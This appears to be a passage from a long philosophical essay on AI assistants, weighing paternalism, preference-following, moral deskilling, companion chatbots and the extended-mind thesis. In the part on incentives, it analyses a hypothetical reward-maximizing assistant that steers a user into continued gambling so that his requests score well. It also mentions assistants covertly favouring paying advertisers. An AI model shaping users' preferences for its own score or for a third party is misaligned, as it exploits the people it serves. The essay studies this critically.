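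Weakness of will is harder to deal with, because the gambler already has the information. Economists call it present bias when people give too little weight to their own future. Sunstein cites research by Gillingham and colleagues on how car buyers responded when misstated fuel-economy figures were corrected. Buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as equivalent to only 16 to 39 cents on the price of the car, even after future costs were discounted at 4 percent a year. Other studies suggest that buyers do pay attention to fuel costs, since they choose different cars when petrol prices change. Sunstein therefore regards present bias in car buying as plausible but unproven. He also notes that neglecting one's future self is a mistake only if that self is the same person, as he and most people believe.

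In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2026) concludes that there is only a presumption in favor of freedom of choice, which large enough harms to people's future selves can override. He argues that bans and mandates are easier to justify when all or most people choose badly. When people differ, gentler steering usually works better, and when they are also well informed and unbiased, there is a good case for leaving them alone. If most people who ask an AI assistant for betting tips are spending pocket money on a hobby, a rule that refuses everyone would spoil the hobby for many to protect a few. An assistant that remembers a user saying he wants to quit betting can treat him differently.

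Sunstein proposes a "choice engine", a system that asks about a person's situation and preferences and then recommends options. The least intrusive kind offers a menu. A moderately paternalistic one puts obstacles in the way of bad options, such as extra clicks or an "Are you sure?" prompt. It might have the gambler read his own words from Monday and confirm that he still wants the tips. A highly paternalistic one forbids bad options or makes them very hard to choose.

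McCord objects that the engine would have to decide what counts as a bias. Enjoying a Saturday bet could be a failure of self-control or a taste for excitement, and if the engine classifies it as a failure, it has set the standard by which it then judges the user. Each recommendation the user accepts also influences what they want next, so after some years their preferences may match the engine's recommendations because the engine formed them. McCord expects people to lose the ability to make real use of their right to opt out. That prediction depends on how far users stop judging for themselves, but his point about who defines a bias holds even if they don't.

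Leaving people without help also has drawbacks. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) describes a dilemma in which people either become overwhelmed by complicated decisions or accept help from systems that frame their choices for them. Koralus would replace persuasion from a central source with tools that help people look for the truth themselves. For the gambler, this might mean an assistant that asks him why he wants to bet and what he expects to happen, rather than one that arranges his options to steer him away from betting.

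Products also shape what people want, sometimes because their makers profit from it. In 2024 Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating customers into buying an expensive car. It gave him ten techniques, along with some remarks about ethics. One technique was to show customers an even more expensive car first, so that the car being sold would seem reasonably priced. A betting company could use the same tricks, and Sunstein wants consumer-protection law to cover them.

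An assistant could also learn to influence its users without anyone intending it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a system that scores points for carrying out whatever its user asks. Let R(s, c) be its score in situation s when the user's request is c. Over a long period its total is

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(sₙ, cₙ).

A system that maximizes this total can raise it by doing better at each request, or by getting the user to make requests on which it scores well. Suppose it scores 1 each Saturday for providing betting tips and 0.4 for helping someone quit, because quitting is difficult. Over ten Saturdays, it scores 10 if the man keeps gambling but only 4 if he asks for help quitting, so it does better if he keeps gambling, although it never disobeys him. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest designing systems that rank outcomes only within a given series of requests and have no preference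 between different series. Such a system would have no incentive to change what its user asks for, but they admit that it is unclear how to build one at scale.

Satisfying a preference does little to show respect for the user if the assistant helped to create that preference. This is a serious problem for the view that AI should follow users' choices, but it isn't a reason to aim at flourishing instead, because a company that can manipulate what its customers want can also choose a definition of flourishing that suits its business.

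### Which choices should count

The best liberal answer to weakness of will appeals to second-order preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. On Saturday the gambler wants to bet, but he also wishes he didn't want to, and he expressed that second-order preference on Monday. An assistant that declines to give him tips can therefore claim to be following his choice, without judging whether gambling is bad. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly distinguish "consented guidance", where a user authorizes a system to bring his actions into line with his higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets the goals.

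Second-order preferences can be as badly formed as any others. A woman whose family taught her that ambition is unfeminine may want a promotion and wish that she didn't. An assistant that always followed second-order preferences would help her stop wanting it. It would be better to ask where her wish not to want the promotion came from, and whether she still endorses that wish after thinking about its origin.

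Preferences can also change. Suppose that a year later the man decides a small weekly bet is a pleasure he can afford. This could be a relapse or a sensible revision of an overly strict resolution. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that new preferences are not always better informed than the ones they replace. Adding up what he wants at different times doesn't solve the problem, because someone would have to decide how much weight each time deserves. An assistant could reasonably give more weight to wishes he has held for months and expressed when calm, but that could still be the wrong choice for him.

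A user who bets can remove some of the uncertainty about what he really wants by choosing in advance how the assistant should treat his later requests. On Monday, he might tell it to refuse him betting tips for six months. If he can cancel this with one message, he will probably do so on Saturday. If he can never cancel it, his past self controls him much as an outsider would. He could instead ask for a day's delay before any cancellation takes effect. If he still wanted to cancel on Sunday, after the matches were over, he would be more likely to have really changed his mind.

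Laukkonen and colleagues also want people to be free to choose among systems, as they would among the coats in Mill's warehouse. Each assistant could then have a definite view of the good life, because users who disliked one could switch to another. This answers much of the worry about a few companies imposing their values, provided that there are enough companies and that users can find out how their assistants differ. It does less to protect the gambler from his own impulses. When his assistant refuses him on Saturday, he can open a competitor's, and companies that compete for users have a reason to please him in that moment.

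### Norms agreed for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose role-based standards that fall between serving a user's choices and serving his good. Under these standards, a general-purpose assistant would behave as a good human assistant does. It would not assume it knows for certain what its user wants. When his options are hard to compare, it would help him understand them without pretending to know which is best. It would recognize that his values can take priority over a passing request, and would let those values change without manipulating them. It would also respect other people, and might refuse to help him harm them.

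On Saturday, such an assistant would remind the gambler of what he said on Monday and ask whether he had changed his mind. If he simply insisted, the assistant would have to choose between respecting his autonomy by giving him the tips and respecting his values by declining, and the ideal of a good assistant doesn't determine which takes priority.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by AI systems to negotiate norms that would settle such questions. They prefer this to adding up everyone's preferences, which the economist John Harsanyi's work might seem to recommend. Harsanyi proved that if an AI and all the people it serves satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, and the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers, then it must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities:

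U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

Here U₁ measures how well an outcome satisfies the first person's preferences, and w₁ is the weight she receives. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people's preferences often can't be put on a common scale. They add that the calculation would be intractable for all of humanity, so a single AI attempting it would probably be much less efficient than many systems serving different people and purposes. Simply counting preferences can also be unfair. Most users might enjoy a model that writes stories by copying published authors, but their enjoyment doesn't cancel the authors' claim, and a negotiated norm could give the authors a veto.

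Norms of this kind settle part of the dispute. People who disagree about what makes life worth living can agree that a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. But a general-purpose assistant has no such settled role. A tipster, a debt adviser and a friend would each owe the gambler something different, so choosing which of them the assistant should resemble largely decides whether he gets his tips. People who disagree about flourishing and choice will therefore disagree about which role the assistant should have.

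Where people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say, each user can have a system that serves his own goals, provided it has little effect on outsiders. For a man betting spare cash, this means following his choices, though it is still hard to say which ones. Where a system does affect others, developers could use the norms that people would accept in a fair negotiation, even if none has taken place. Gabriel discusses Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a well-known way to imagine such a negotiation, in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Someone who didn't know whether she would be a compulsive gambler or a person who enjoys an occasional bet might well choose an assistant that gives tips by default but allows people to lock themselves out. That seems a sensible rule that neither a liberal nor a defender of flourishing has much reason to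 reject.

Someone still has to carry out the thought experiment, and in practice it would probably be the developer. Existing agreements give some reason for concern. Gabriel cites a survey by Jobin and colleagues of 84 AI ethics documents, which converged on five principles: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents differed over what these principles meant and who had to follow them. Private companies had produced the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were underrepresented. Role-based norms therefore shift much of the dispute to who gets to agree on them. It is easier to argue in public about a rule on betting tips than about the good life, but recovering gamblers and their families would probably write a different rule than betting companies would.

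## The case that some human capacities should not be handed over

Suppose a father asks an AI assistant to write his speech for his daughter's wedding. The speech is better than anything he could have written, and it moves the guests to tears. A liberal would say that he chose this and that the assistant served him well. Others think he gave up something he should have kept, because they believe that reasoning, creating, caring for others and making one's own decisions are parts of a good life, and that their value doesn't lie only in the results.

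The case for doing some things ourselves does not depend on our doing them better than AI. Someone who wants clean water doesn't care whether a person or a pump delivers it, but a father who writes a wedding speech also works out what he wants to tell his daughter, and an AI assistant can supply only the text. Similarly, nobody can have a friendship on someone else's behalf. Perfectionists explain the value of such activities by equating well-being with developing human capacities, but a person can value them without accepting that theory.

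### Three reasons for keeping a capacity

Exercising a capacity may be good in itself. People may also need it when a tool fails or to check the tool's work. A sailor needs to be able to find her position when satellite navigation goes down, and an editor has to know French to tell whether a program has translated a French novel accurately. Each reason supports keeping different capacities.

| Capacity | Good in itself? | Needed if the tool fails? | Needed to check the tool? |
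|---|---|---|---|
| Singing | Yes, for many people | No | No |
| Comforting a friend | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Finding a ship's position without satellites | For a few enthusiasts | Yes | Yes |
| Reading French | For many people | Sometimes | Yes |
| Long division | For very few people | Rarely, since calculators are everywhere | No, a rough estimate is enough |

These arguments also differ on who should keep a capacity and how skilled they need to be. If singing is good in itself, each person has to sing for herself, but she needn't sing well. One good navigator can protect everyone on a ship. An editor who checks a program's translations has to be able to spot its mistakes, which may take almost as much skill as translating.

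A tool that never made mistakes or broke down would remove the need for backups and checks, but it wouldn't make singing any less worthwhile. The argument that we should think for ourselves because AI makes errors therefore weakens as AI improves.

### The Pope's argument

Pope Leo XIV makes the religious case in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching. He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the social and economic changes of his time (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

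In paragraph 100 of his encyclical, Leo XIV warns that ready-made answers can weaken people's creativity and judgement. Case and VanderWeele, in *Grandeur of Humanity in the Age of AI*, quote him as blaming "the ease with which results are obtained". Researchers can test this causal claim, and a reader needn't be Catholic to accept it. In her commentary on the encyclical, Lushombo (2026), a professor at the Jesuit School of Theology, stresses the moral claim that people have a responsibility to seek the truth with their own minds, and that machines ought not to replace it. On this view, someone who simply accepted an infallible machine's answers would still be neglecting a duty.

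The duty, however, is more plausibly to judge which sources to trust and to take responsibility for one's decisions. It can't be to work everything out alone, because people take most of what they know from doctors, teachers and reference books, and Catholics take some of it from the Church. A woman could ask an assistant about care homes and still fulfil the duty, as long as she made the decision about her mother herself.

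Paragraph 107 concerns who decides which moral views a machine reflects. The assistant's advice about care homes will reflect some view of what children owe their parents, and that view may come from the developer. Case and VanderWeele report Leo's fear that, because AI seems objective, people will mistake its designers' cultural assumptions for the nature of things. The danger is greater for users who have stopped forming their own moral views, because they have nothing to compare the advice with.

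In paragraphs 112 to 120, Leo treats limits as a condition of growth. This could be true of the father's speech. Because he is slow to find words, he has to spend several evenings thinking about his daughter, and he may understand her better by the end. But not every limit helps people grow. Most people learn nothing from short sight that would justify taking away their glasses. To apply Leo's idea, someone has to say which limits do help, and that will often depend on the person. Leo doesn't reject AI, but he wants education about it to include learning when not to use it.

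### Means and ends

A secular argument reaches many of the same conclusions. In *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, VanderWeele and Teubner (2026) argue that many of AI's benefits are instrumental, meaning that they help people get other good things, while many of its threats concern things that are good in themselves. An assistant that plans a holiday, for example, saves time that the traveller can use for something else. They argue that reasoning, creativity, relationships, meaning and joy are part of flourishing itself. They encourage people to keep writing their own poems even when a machine's seem better, and compare this to preferring a present one's spouse chose with care over one an AI system picked without the spouse's knowledge.

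This contrast doesn't show that the threats outweigh the benefits. VanderWeele and Teubner list robotic surgery among AI's good uses and count health as an end in itself. An operation is only a means, but it can give a patient another twenty years of reasoning, creating and loving, which matters more than losing a little practice at writing poems.

Their proposed test also doesn't fit their argument well. They want randomized trials of whether AI products increase or decrease flourishing, and suggest VanderWeele's questionnaire as one measure. The questionnaire doesn't ask about knowledge or skill, so a product that left its users cheerful and healthy but much worse at following an argument could still do well in such a trial. If reasoning is part of flourishing, the trials should measure it too.

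VanderWeele and Teubner also suggest that institutions require people to show they can do a task alone before using AI for it, so that they can evaluate what it produces. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how such a rule would affect productivity in the long term. Their argument is about checking AI's work, so it applies to a programmer much more than to the father at the wedding.

### Losing practice at moral judgement

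In *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling*, Green defines moral deskilling as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. The philosopher Shannon Vallor developed the idea. *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by practising them. A child becomes honest by telling the truth many times, at first with guidance from someone who is already honest. Similarly, a soldier learns by judging when force is justified and seeing what follows. If autonomous weapons make those judgements, the soldier loses the practice, and with it the skill on which military virtue depends.

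Vallor accepts for the sake of argument that machines might choose targets better than soldiers do. She thinks the loss of soldiers' moral skills would still matter, because such skills are valuable in themselves. People regret the decline of handicrafts even when factories make equally good objects, and she considers moral skill far more valuable than skill at a craft.

But soldiers aren't the only people affected by their decisions. If machines killed fewer civilians, keeping soldiers in charge for the sake of their moral development would mean more civilian deaths. A patient would likewise object to a worse operation that gave her surgeon a chance to flourish. An activity's benefit to the person doing it is a much better reason to keep it when that person suffers the consequences of her own mistakes, as the father does with his speech. Vallor agrees that civilian casualties must count.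 She prefers to automate only the decisions where human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate, leave the rest to soldiers, and use AI to give them better information and feedback.

Her second argument, about checking machines, avoids this problem. A program might detect cyberattacks but need a human supervisor's approval for each counterattack. To know when to overrule it, the supervisor needs expertise that people acquire by making many such decisions and learning from the results. If the program has always made them, he has had no practice. He may also have only a fraction of a second to decide. A rule that requires human approval might then protect nobody. Vallor doubts that simulators could supply the missing experience, because simulated decisions lack the moral gravity of real ones.

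Adam Poulsen, in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), replies that people will need moral reasoning for as long as they deal with anyone else. This is a good answer to the fear that they will lose it altogether. But a man can be fair to his children without knowing how much force is proportionate in a cyberattack, so dealing with his family won't prepare him to supervise a program that makes such decisions.

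Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, objects that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing the right traits. If he is right, better training for each soldier won't be enough. There is little direct evidence on either side. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that conceptual and narrative reviews dominate the literature on moral deskilling. Researchers have better measurements of technical skills, such as those of doctors who work with AI.

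### Achievement

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Sedol retired in 2019, saying he could no longer be at the top even if he became the number one player. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) use his case to introduce a broader worry that automation leaves people with less to be proud of at work.

Danaher and Nyholm judge an achievement by four things: how valuable the outcome is, whether the person caused it by more than luck, how much they committed to it, and whether they acted voluntarily. None of these settles the matter alone, since a man who runs a marathon at gunpoint has still achieved something even though he didn't act voluntarily. Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation usually weakens the first three. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm may work very hard,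 but he has no chance to plan or improve anything. Tubali describes another of Nyholm's examples in *The hidden cost of letting AI make your life easier*. During AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, a DeepMind employee placed the program's stones on the board, but nobody thinks that he beat the champion.

Automation can also make new achievements possible. A biologist who no longer counts cells by hand may have time to design a better experiment. Danaher and Nyholm show how workers in particular jobs can lose opportunities for achievement, but whether people overall have fewer such opportunities depends on what they do instead and who gets to do it. Danaher and Nyholm expect the creative and supervisory work to go mainly to a small elite. They suggest employers could emphasise other sources of meaning, such as autonomy and a sense of community, but worry that these will seem empty to someone whose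 whole job is stapling papers.

Lee Sedol's case complicates the claim that activities keep their value when machines do them better. AlphaGo didn't stop him from playing, and Go was as difficult and beautiful as before, but he could no longer be the best. People who value an activity because they could be the best at it lose something when a machine surpasses them, even if they never hand the activity over. The father's speech is different, because he can still mean every word of it however well machines write.

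### Relational chatbots

In *Can We Remain Human in the Age of AI?*, VanderWeele calls on developers to stop making relational chatbots, which are designed to act as a user's friend or romantic partner. He and Teubner cite surveys in which 72 percent of American teenagers said they had tried an AI companion and 33 percent said they used AI companions for social interaction and relationships.

VanderWeele accepts that such chatbots may relieve loneliness for a while, but argues that they also take up time and weaken the motivation to meet people. Because they are so agreeable, they may lead users to expect more sympathy than a real friend or partner can give. He approves of chatbots that help autistic children practise social skills or students practise civil debate, as long as they lead users back to other people.

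One objection is that VanderWeele wants to abolish these products before anyone has established their long-term effects. He calls those effects "likely" detrimental, and he and Teubner ask for studies of how relational chatbots affect lasting loneliness and the formation of relationships. The effects probably also depend on what a user would otherwise be doing. A housebound widower may have nobody else to talk to at two in the morning, and banning the chatbot wouldn't change that. VanderWeele's own standard, whether a product leads people back to each other, would allow a chatbot that encouraged the widower to ring his sister.

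VanderWeele and Teubner have a better argument, which concerns people who don't use chatbots. If half the teenagers in a school spend their evenings with AI companions, a girl who avoids them has fewer people to see, and she can't fix that through her own choices. VanderWeele and Teubner admit that such effects on the wider community are hard to measure, but the effects give a school or a parent a reason to act that doesn't depend on overriding anyone for his own good. For now, the case for keeping relational chatbots away from children is much stronger than the case for taking them away from adults.

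### Long division and drudgery

Few people regret no longer doing long division by hand, although it is a form of reasoning. A defender of human capacities can argue that reasoning in general is part of a good life, but that no particular use of it is essential. Someone who never divides by hand can still reason about her work, her politics and her children's quarrels.

But she could give up each of those in turn with the same excuse. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) raises the related worry that people may always delegate the same narrow skill first and so lose it, and offers no sure way to prevent this. It is therefore more useful to ask what reasoning a person still does than whether a particular skill should never be handed over. Her answer will depend on the life she wants. In *Offloading Ourselves* (The New Atlantis, 2026), the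 American Enterprise Institute's Council on AI Ethics thinks people should ask who they hope to become before asking what to do about AI, and expects their answers to differ.

Praising effort can also make drudgery sound noble. VanderWeele and Teubner say that frustrating creative work can develop patience and fortitude, but washing sheets by hand can too, and that is no reason to give up washing machines. Danaher and Nyholm avoid this mistake by holding that arbitrary difficulty adds nothing to an achievement. A cook with a working tap deserves no extra credit for her soup if she fetches the water from a distant well. Danaher and Nyholm add that finding an easier way can be an achievement in itself.

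Nyholm's rule, as Tubali reports it, is that AI adds meaning to life when it takes over meaningless tasks and threatens meaning when it takes over meaningful ones. But many tasks are both. A woman who looks after her mother may be glad to let a machine do the laundry. She may find bathing her mother exhausting, but that may also be when her mother talks most freely. She can better decide which tasks to keep than someone who has never done them.

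Paid work raises the same difficulty. Case and VanderWeele quote Leo's description of work as "a normal path toward maturity, development, and personal fulfilment", and Leo wants employers who introduce AI to protect jobs and retraining. Work can be all of those things, but someone who staples papers may get little from her job except wages. Protecting her income matters, but that doesn't require keeping the task.

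### People who need a tool in order to act

A defence of human capacities shouldn't become a defence of doing without tools, because some disabled people need tools to exercise those capacities. A woman with motor neurone disease who can no longer speak or type may write with a system that follows her eye movements. Without it she would be less able to argue, create, comfort her friends and make her wishes known, which are the activities the argument is meant to protect. Some philosophers would count the system as part of her mind, but she would have reason to object to losing it even if they were wrong.

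VanderWeele and Teubner recommend that people ask, each time they use AI, how to keep it from weakening their minds. They say that people unwilling to do this may be better off without AI. That might be sensible advice for a student writing an essay, but it would require this woman to justify herself every time she wanted to speak.

They also describe reason as part of what makes us human, but if a good life requires sophisticated reasoning, people with severe intellectual disabilities seem to be excluded from it. Leo can answer that his argument rests on the dignity of every person and gives special attention to the weakest. A secular defender can answer that people flourish by using whatever capacities they have, so someone who can't follow an argument can still flourish by loving her brother and choosing her own clothes.

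Even the woman with the eye-tracking system may want to keep doing some things herself. Suppose the system starts to predict whole sentences from a few letters. Correcting a prediction takes her several minutes, so she often accepts one that is close to what she meant. She may be happy to order lunch that way and still insist on spelling out every word of a letter to her son.

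## The case that relying on tools extends the mind

People were arguing about tools for thinking long before eye-tracking systems existed. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth shows King Thamus his invention of letters and promises that it will make people wiser and improve their memories. Thamus thinks instead that people who rely on writing will stop practising their memory, and will read about many things without being taught, so that they seem wise when they aren't. He also thinks Theuth is too fond of his own invention to judge it.

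Thamus was right that people memorise less when they can write things down. Cash and colleagues cite considerable evidence that people who can store information outside their heads while learning are less likely to recall it later, partly because they put in less effort. But Thamus considered only what people could do without written text. With it, a reader can compare two long arguments line by line, and a mathematician can check a proof too long to hold in her head. He also didn't distinguish between having no reason to use an ability and no longer having it. Sam Gilbert, co-author of *Cognitive Offloading*, thinks maps gave people less incentive to memorise routes but left them able to do it (quoted in Pillay, 2026, *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*).

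Socrates adds that a reader who questions a written text finds only the same words again, and that the text can't correct a reader who misunderstands it. This objection doesn't apply to an AI assistant, because a student who doesn't follow one explanation can ask for another. But an assistant makes Thamus's worry about seeming wise more serious, because a student can use it to answer the kind of question that would have exposed someone who had borrowed an argument from a scroll.

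### Otto's notebook

Thamus called written characters external things, no part of the people who use them. In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that such things can be part of a person's mind. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which a player fits falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that rotating a shape 90 degrees in one's head takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it with a button takes about 300, including about 200 to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not just to put it in place.

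Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates the image as fast as the button does. If the implant's work counts as part of her thinking, they see no good reason to exclude the button's. Their general rule, which philosophers call the parity principle, is that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before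 he looked it up, because his notebook entry guides his actions as her memory guides hers.

Clark and Chalmers reject the objection that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and finds out where the museum is by reading it. They say this adds a needless step to the explanation, like explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. Otto could lose the notebook, but they don't think this matters, since Inga could lose the use of her memory by drinking too much. They argue that people should use the word "belief" this broadly, whether or not they already do, because the broader use groups together cases that work alike.

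A critic can still argue in the other direction that if reading a note isn't remembering, putting the notebook inside Otto's skull wouldn't make it remembering. The parity principle can't settle which of these intuitions to trust.

The theory also needs limits, because otherwise every book a person could borrow from a library would count as part of their mind. Clark and Chalmers identify three features that make Otto's case convincing. The notebook is constantly available, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant. He can easily find the information in it. And he automatically accepts what he finds there, as Inga accepts what she remembers. They are less sure about a fourth feature, that Otto consciously endorsed the information in the past and wrote it down for that reason. In 1998 they thought the internet would fail several of these tests for most people.

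### Judging people without their tools

If Clark and Chalmers are right, testing Otto's memory without his notebook is like testing Inga's after disabling part of her brain. This challenges anyone who measures a tool's effect on people by how they perform without it. In the invented algebra class, students scored 90 with an assistant and 60 without it. A defender of the extended mind can ask why 60 should count as their real ability.

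The answer depends partly on where they will need algebra. Their unaided score is a better guide to how they will do in an exam hall, and their aided score to how they will do in an office where everybody has an assistant. But the fall of 30 points doesn't prove that the assistant was part of their minds. A pianist plays worse when the radiator fails and the room is freezing, but the radiator isn't part of her mind. The students would also have to meet the conditions that Otto meets, and most probably don't consult an assistant as constantly as he consults his notebook. The argument is much stronger for Otto and for the woman with the eye-tracking system, because testing them without their tools would measure little except their illness.

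### Clark on generative AI

Andy Clark has since applied the theory to generative AI. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* quotes a 2025 article in which he argues that brains specialise in getting help from their surroundings, and that it makes no difference to the brain where the work is done. He finds people strangely reluctant to accept that they are hybrids of brain and tool. Transformer concludes that relying on Google Maps is not inherently harmful, provided that its directions are always available and rarely wrong.

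An assistant answers questions on almost any subject, so its users can't assume it is equally reliable on all of them. Clark therefore adds the condition that people learn when to trust it. In *AI may blunt our thinking skills* (Frankel, 2025), he recommends treating AI as a colleague who sometimes has great ideas and is sometimes "entirely off the rails". He thinks people can usually trust it to gather widely available information, though they should still check the results. For other work, he wants them to think about the subject before they ask.

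Some evidence supports that advice. Pillay describes a study by researchers at the universities of Chicago and Toronto in which people analysed documents and wrote a critical argument. When they had enough time, using AI from the start made their work worse, partly because they remembered less and stuck to the model's first framing of the issue. People who turned to AI after thinking the issue through engaged more deeply with opposing views. But when time was short, having AI from the start helped.

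Clark's advice to treat an assistant as an erratic colleague is hard to reconcile with the 1998 theory. Otto's notebook counted as part of his mind partly because he accepted its contents automatically. Someone who follows Clark's advice doesn't accept the assistant's answers automatically, so by the original conditions they aren't part of her mind. If she does accept them automatically, they may qualify, but then she is ignoring the advice. Clark could reply that people sometimes doubt their own memories, and those memories are still part of their minds. The user might also learn to trust the assistant fully on spelling but hardly at all on law.

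Clark no longer relies on the comparison with a notebook. He told Pillay that AI is "not quite a person, but it certainly isn't a notebook", and that the nearest comparisons are a long-term couple, a think tank or a sports team. He distinguishes delegating to AI from cooperating with it. At best, a user's questions improve the AI's answers, which then help her ask better questions. He still wants people to think of themselves as extended minds, because he expects them to take more care over something they regard as part of themselves than over something they use to offload unwanted tasks.

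### What happens to the effort saved

Another defence of offloading is that attention is scarce, so people who hand routine mental work to tools can give more attention to work that matters more. This argument doesn't depend on whether tools are part of the mind. Lauren Richmond, a psychologist at Stony Brook University, told Frankel that offloading can free people to handle more complex tasks such as solving problems. *High-dimensional Metaverse Platforms and the Virtually Extended Self* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote that offloading "releases us from the limitations of our animal brains".

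The Tetris player saves about 700 milliseconds each time she rotates a shape with the button instead of in her imagination. She benefits from the faster rotation even if she spends that time waiting, but she benefits more if she uses it to plan where the next shape will go.

So the economic argument works only if people put the effort they save to good use. Suppose an AI assistant writes up a doctor's notes and saves her an hour a day. She might use the hour well, by seeing patients who would otherwise have waited or getting home in time for supper with her children. But her clinic might fill it with another doctor's notes to approve. And if she used to notice what she had missed while writing up a case, she has also lost a chance to catch those omissions.

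People may also spend the time they save on a task that they later offload. Clark acknowledges to Frankel that "offloading begets offloading" can happen, as people who use their brains less come to offload more. Sometimes the better use of their time depends on the skill they gave up. A student who no longer does long division by hand has more time for algebra, but one who skips learning algebra to make time for physics will struggle with the physics.

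### How an assistant differs from a notebook

Otto wrote everything in his notebook himself. An AI assistant can store what he tells it, but it can also produce text that nobody has written before. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) coin "midtended" for thinking that involves such a system. They place it between creation that a person directs from within and extended processes that draw on things outside the body.

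Suppose Otto replaces his notebook with an assistant on his phone. He asks it for the museum's address, which he saved last week. Then he asks whether he can safely take a new sleeping pill with his other medicines.

| Condition | Notebook | Assistant, asked for the saved address | Assistant, asked about the pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantly available | Yes, unless he loses it | Only while the service is running | Only while the service is running |
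| Easy to consult | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensible to accept automatically | Yes | Yes, if it repeats his own words | No |
| Endorsed by Otto in the past | Yes | Yes | No |

The assistant can reasonably replace the notebook when he wants the address, but when he asks about the pill, it is closer to what Transformer calls "an oracle you consult". He would be unwise to trust it the way he trusts his own notes.

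Otto also does most of the thinking when he uses a notebook. *The extended mind* doesn't require this, but *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes a later work in which Clark says that the human organism remains "the core and currently the most active element" of extended thinking. Otto is probably not the most active element if an assistant plans his whole day and he only follows the plan.

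Who decides when to consult a tool may also matter. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built a chatbot that answers questions by searching 58 of Clark's publications, and asked whether the language model and its library formed an extended system, as Otto and his notebook do. They concluded that the model and library did not, partly because Otto decides when to open his notebook, whereas a separate program ran the search and gave the results to the model. A person whose phone sends suggestions unprompted is in a position more like the model's than Otto's.

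Otto owns his notebook, but a company owns the assistant and can replace the model overnight, raise the price or close the service. Clark also worries about power cuts and cyberattacks. *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability* (Oliveira, 2025) proposes maintainability as a further criterion for counting AI as part of someone's mind. Otto can maintain his notebook by crossing out a wrong address, but he can't repair a language model.

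The owner may have other aims as well. Suppose a private gallery pays the owner for visitors, and the assistant starts directing Otto there when he asks for the museum. He goes, because he has learned to accept its directions. Inga's memory can be mistaken too, but no company earns money by changing it. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, and gave no definite answer. He might well not notice the change. In a 2019 experiment that Frankel describes, researchers secretly added a word to lists that volunteers had typed, and the volunteers didn't notice.

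### Dependence on other people

Defenders of the extended mind can reply that people have always depended on others for what they know, as Inga did when she heard about the exhibition from a friend. Clark and Chalmers allow that a person's partner, secretary or accountant might hold some of his beliefs, if he trusts them, relies on them and can reach them easily enough. They even suggest that a waiter could store a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals. Hardly anyone can check everything that a doctor, a bank or an encyclopaedia tells them, and all of these can change without the permission of the people who rely on them.

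This is a good answer to the complaint that an assistant supplies things its user never knew, but it doesn't remove the worry about whom the assistant serves. Accountants and doctors can lose their licences for betraying the people they serve. An assistant also doesn't depend on its user the way partners in a couple depend on each other. Pillay thinks no earlier relationship, with tools or with people, has been lopsided in this way. The reply also changes the defence, since most people who trust an accountant don't think he is part of their mind. They think he is competent and on their side, and a company would have to show the same about its assistant.

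Defenders can also point out that brains can change overnight. If a stroke destroyed Inga's memory, we wouldn't conclude that the memory had never been hers, but we would call the stroke a terrible injury. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. If Otto's assistant is part of his mind, a company that alters it without his consent does much worse than update its software. The company can't defend Otto's dependence by calling the assistant part of him and then change it at will as company property.

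### When the defence fails

A tool can be part of someone's mind and still be bad for them, since bad habits of thought are part of people's minds too. According to Frankel, Clark regards extending the mind as neither good nor bad in itself. A company that defends its assistant as an extension of the mind therefore has to show that it is good for customers, not just that they use it constantly.

The defence fails if users won't have the assistant when they need the ability they handed over, as the student won't in the exam. It also fails if the assistant puts an advertiser's interests ahead of theirs, if they can't take their records with them when they leave, or if they can't tell when the assistant is wrong. Beginners are much like Vallor's supervisor, who had no practice at the decisions he was meant to check, so people who learned their subject without AI may find it easiest to meet Clark's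 condition of learning when to trust it.

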